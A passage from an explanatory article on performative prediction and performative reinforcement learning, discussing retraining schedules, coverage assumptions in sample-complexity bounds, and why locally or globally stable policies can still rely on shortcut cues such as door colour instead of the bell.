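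Work on supervised learning, where a model makes predictions from labelled examples, shows a similar trade-off. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares releasing a model after every small update with releasing it after many. Frequent releases work well when each release changes the data only slightly, while waiting is expected to work better when releases change the data a lot. For one choice of schedule, and ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes roughly 100 releases and 100 samples with frequent releases, or 10 releases and 1,000 samples with waiting. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), concludes that the better schedule depends on whether it is harder to collect samples or to release models.

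All these comparisons concern how quickly and cheaply training settles. None of them tests which cues the final policy relies on.

### A stable policy can still use a shortcut

Suppose the bell hangs above the blue door in every room where the door agent works. An agent that follows the paint earns the full reward there, so no policy can do better. Its policy is both stable and optimal as defined above, because both definitions consider only reward in the environment that follows deployment. Retraining could therefore produce the same shortcut every time.

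People's reactions can even make a shortcut more reliable. For example, the bell might start above the grey door in 10% of rooms, but the staff notice which door the agent prefers and move the bells to suit it. If the share of these rooms halves every week, it falls to about 0.08% in the eighth week. Developers who wait eight weeks and train only on the last week's data will see almost no failures. If they weight all eight weeks equally, the share in their training data is about 2.5%. Retraining early, or keeping old data, would therefore give the agent a better chance to learn about the bell.

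An agent's own behavior can also keep failures out of the data. Mandal and colleagues' proofs for limited data assume that the deployed policy visits every situation that the best policy for the new environment would visit. For each state and action, they divide how often the best policy takes that action in that state by how often the deployed policy does, and they assume this ratio never exceeds a limit *B*. If the best policy takes an action 10% of the time and the deployed policy takes it 0.1% of the time, *B* must be at least 100. The number of samples in their guarantee grows with *B*², so a tenfold larger *B* requires a hundred times as much data. No amount of data is enough if the deployed policy never takes an action that the best policy takes.

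Whether deployed policies pass a test of stability can depend heavily on which situations the test counts, as a more recent result shows. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies environments that may react abruptly, where a single stable policy might not exist. Developers instead choose a policy at random from a collection at the start of each run. The collection is locally stable if no change of action looks worthwhile on average, with each situation weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it. It is globally stable if no other policy would earn more reward overall, including policies that reach different situations.

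Mandal proves that a suitable training method can always approach local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts. He also constructs an example in which one collection of policies is perfectly stable locally, but every possible collection falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. An agent can therefore have nothing to correct on its usual routes even though a better policy exists elsewhere.

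But global stability would not rule out a shortcut. In the ordinary T-Maze, an agent that forgets the signal once it has chosen its route earns as much as any policy can. It passes both tests of stability but fails in the icy maze.
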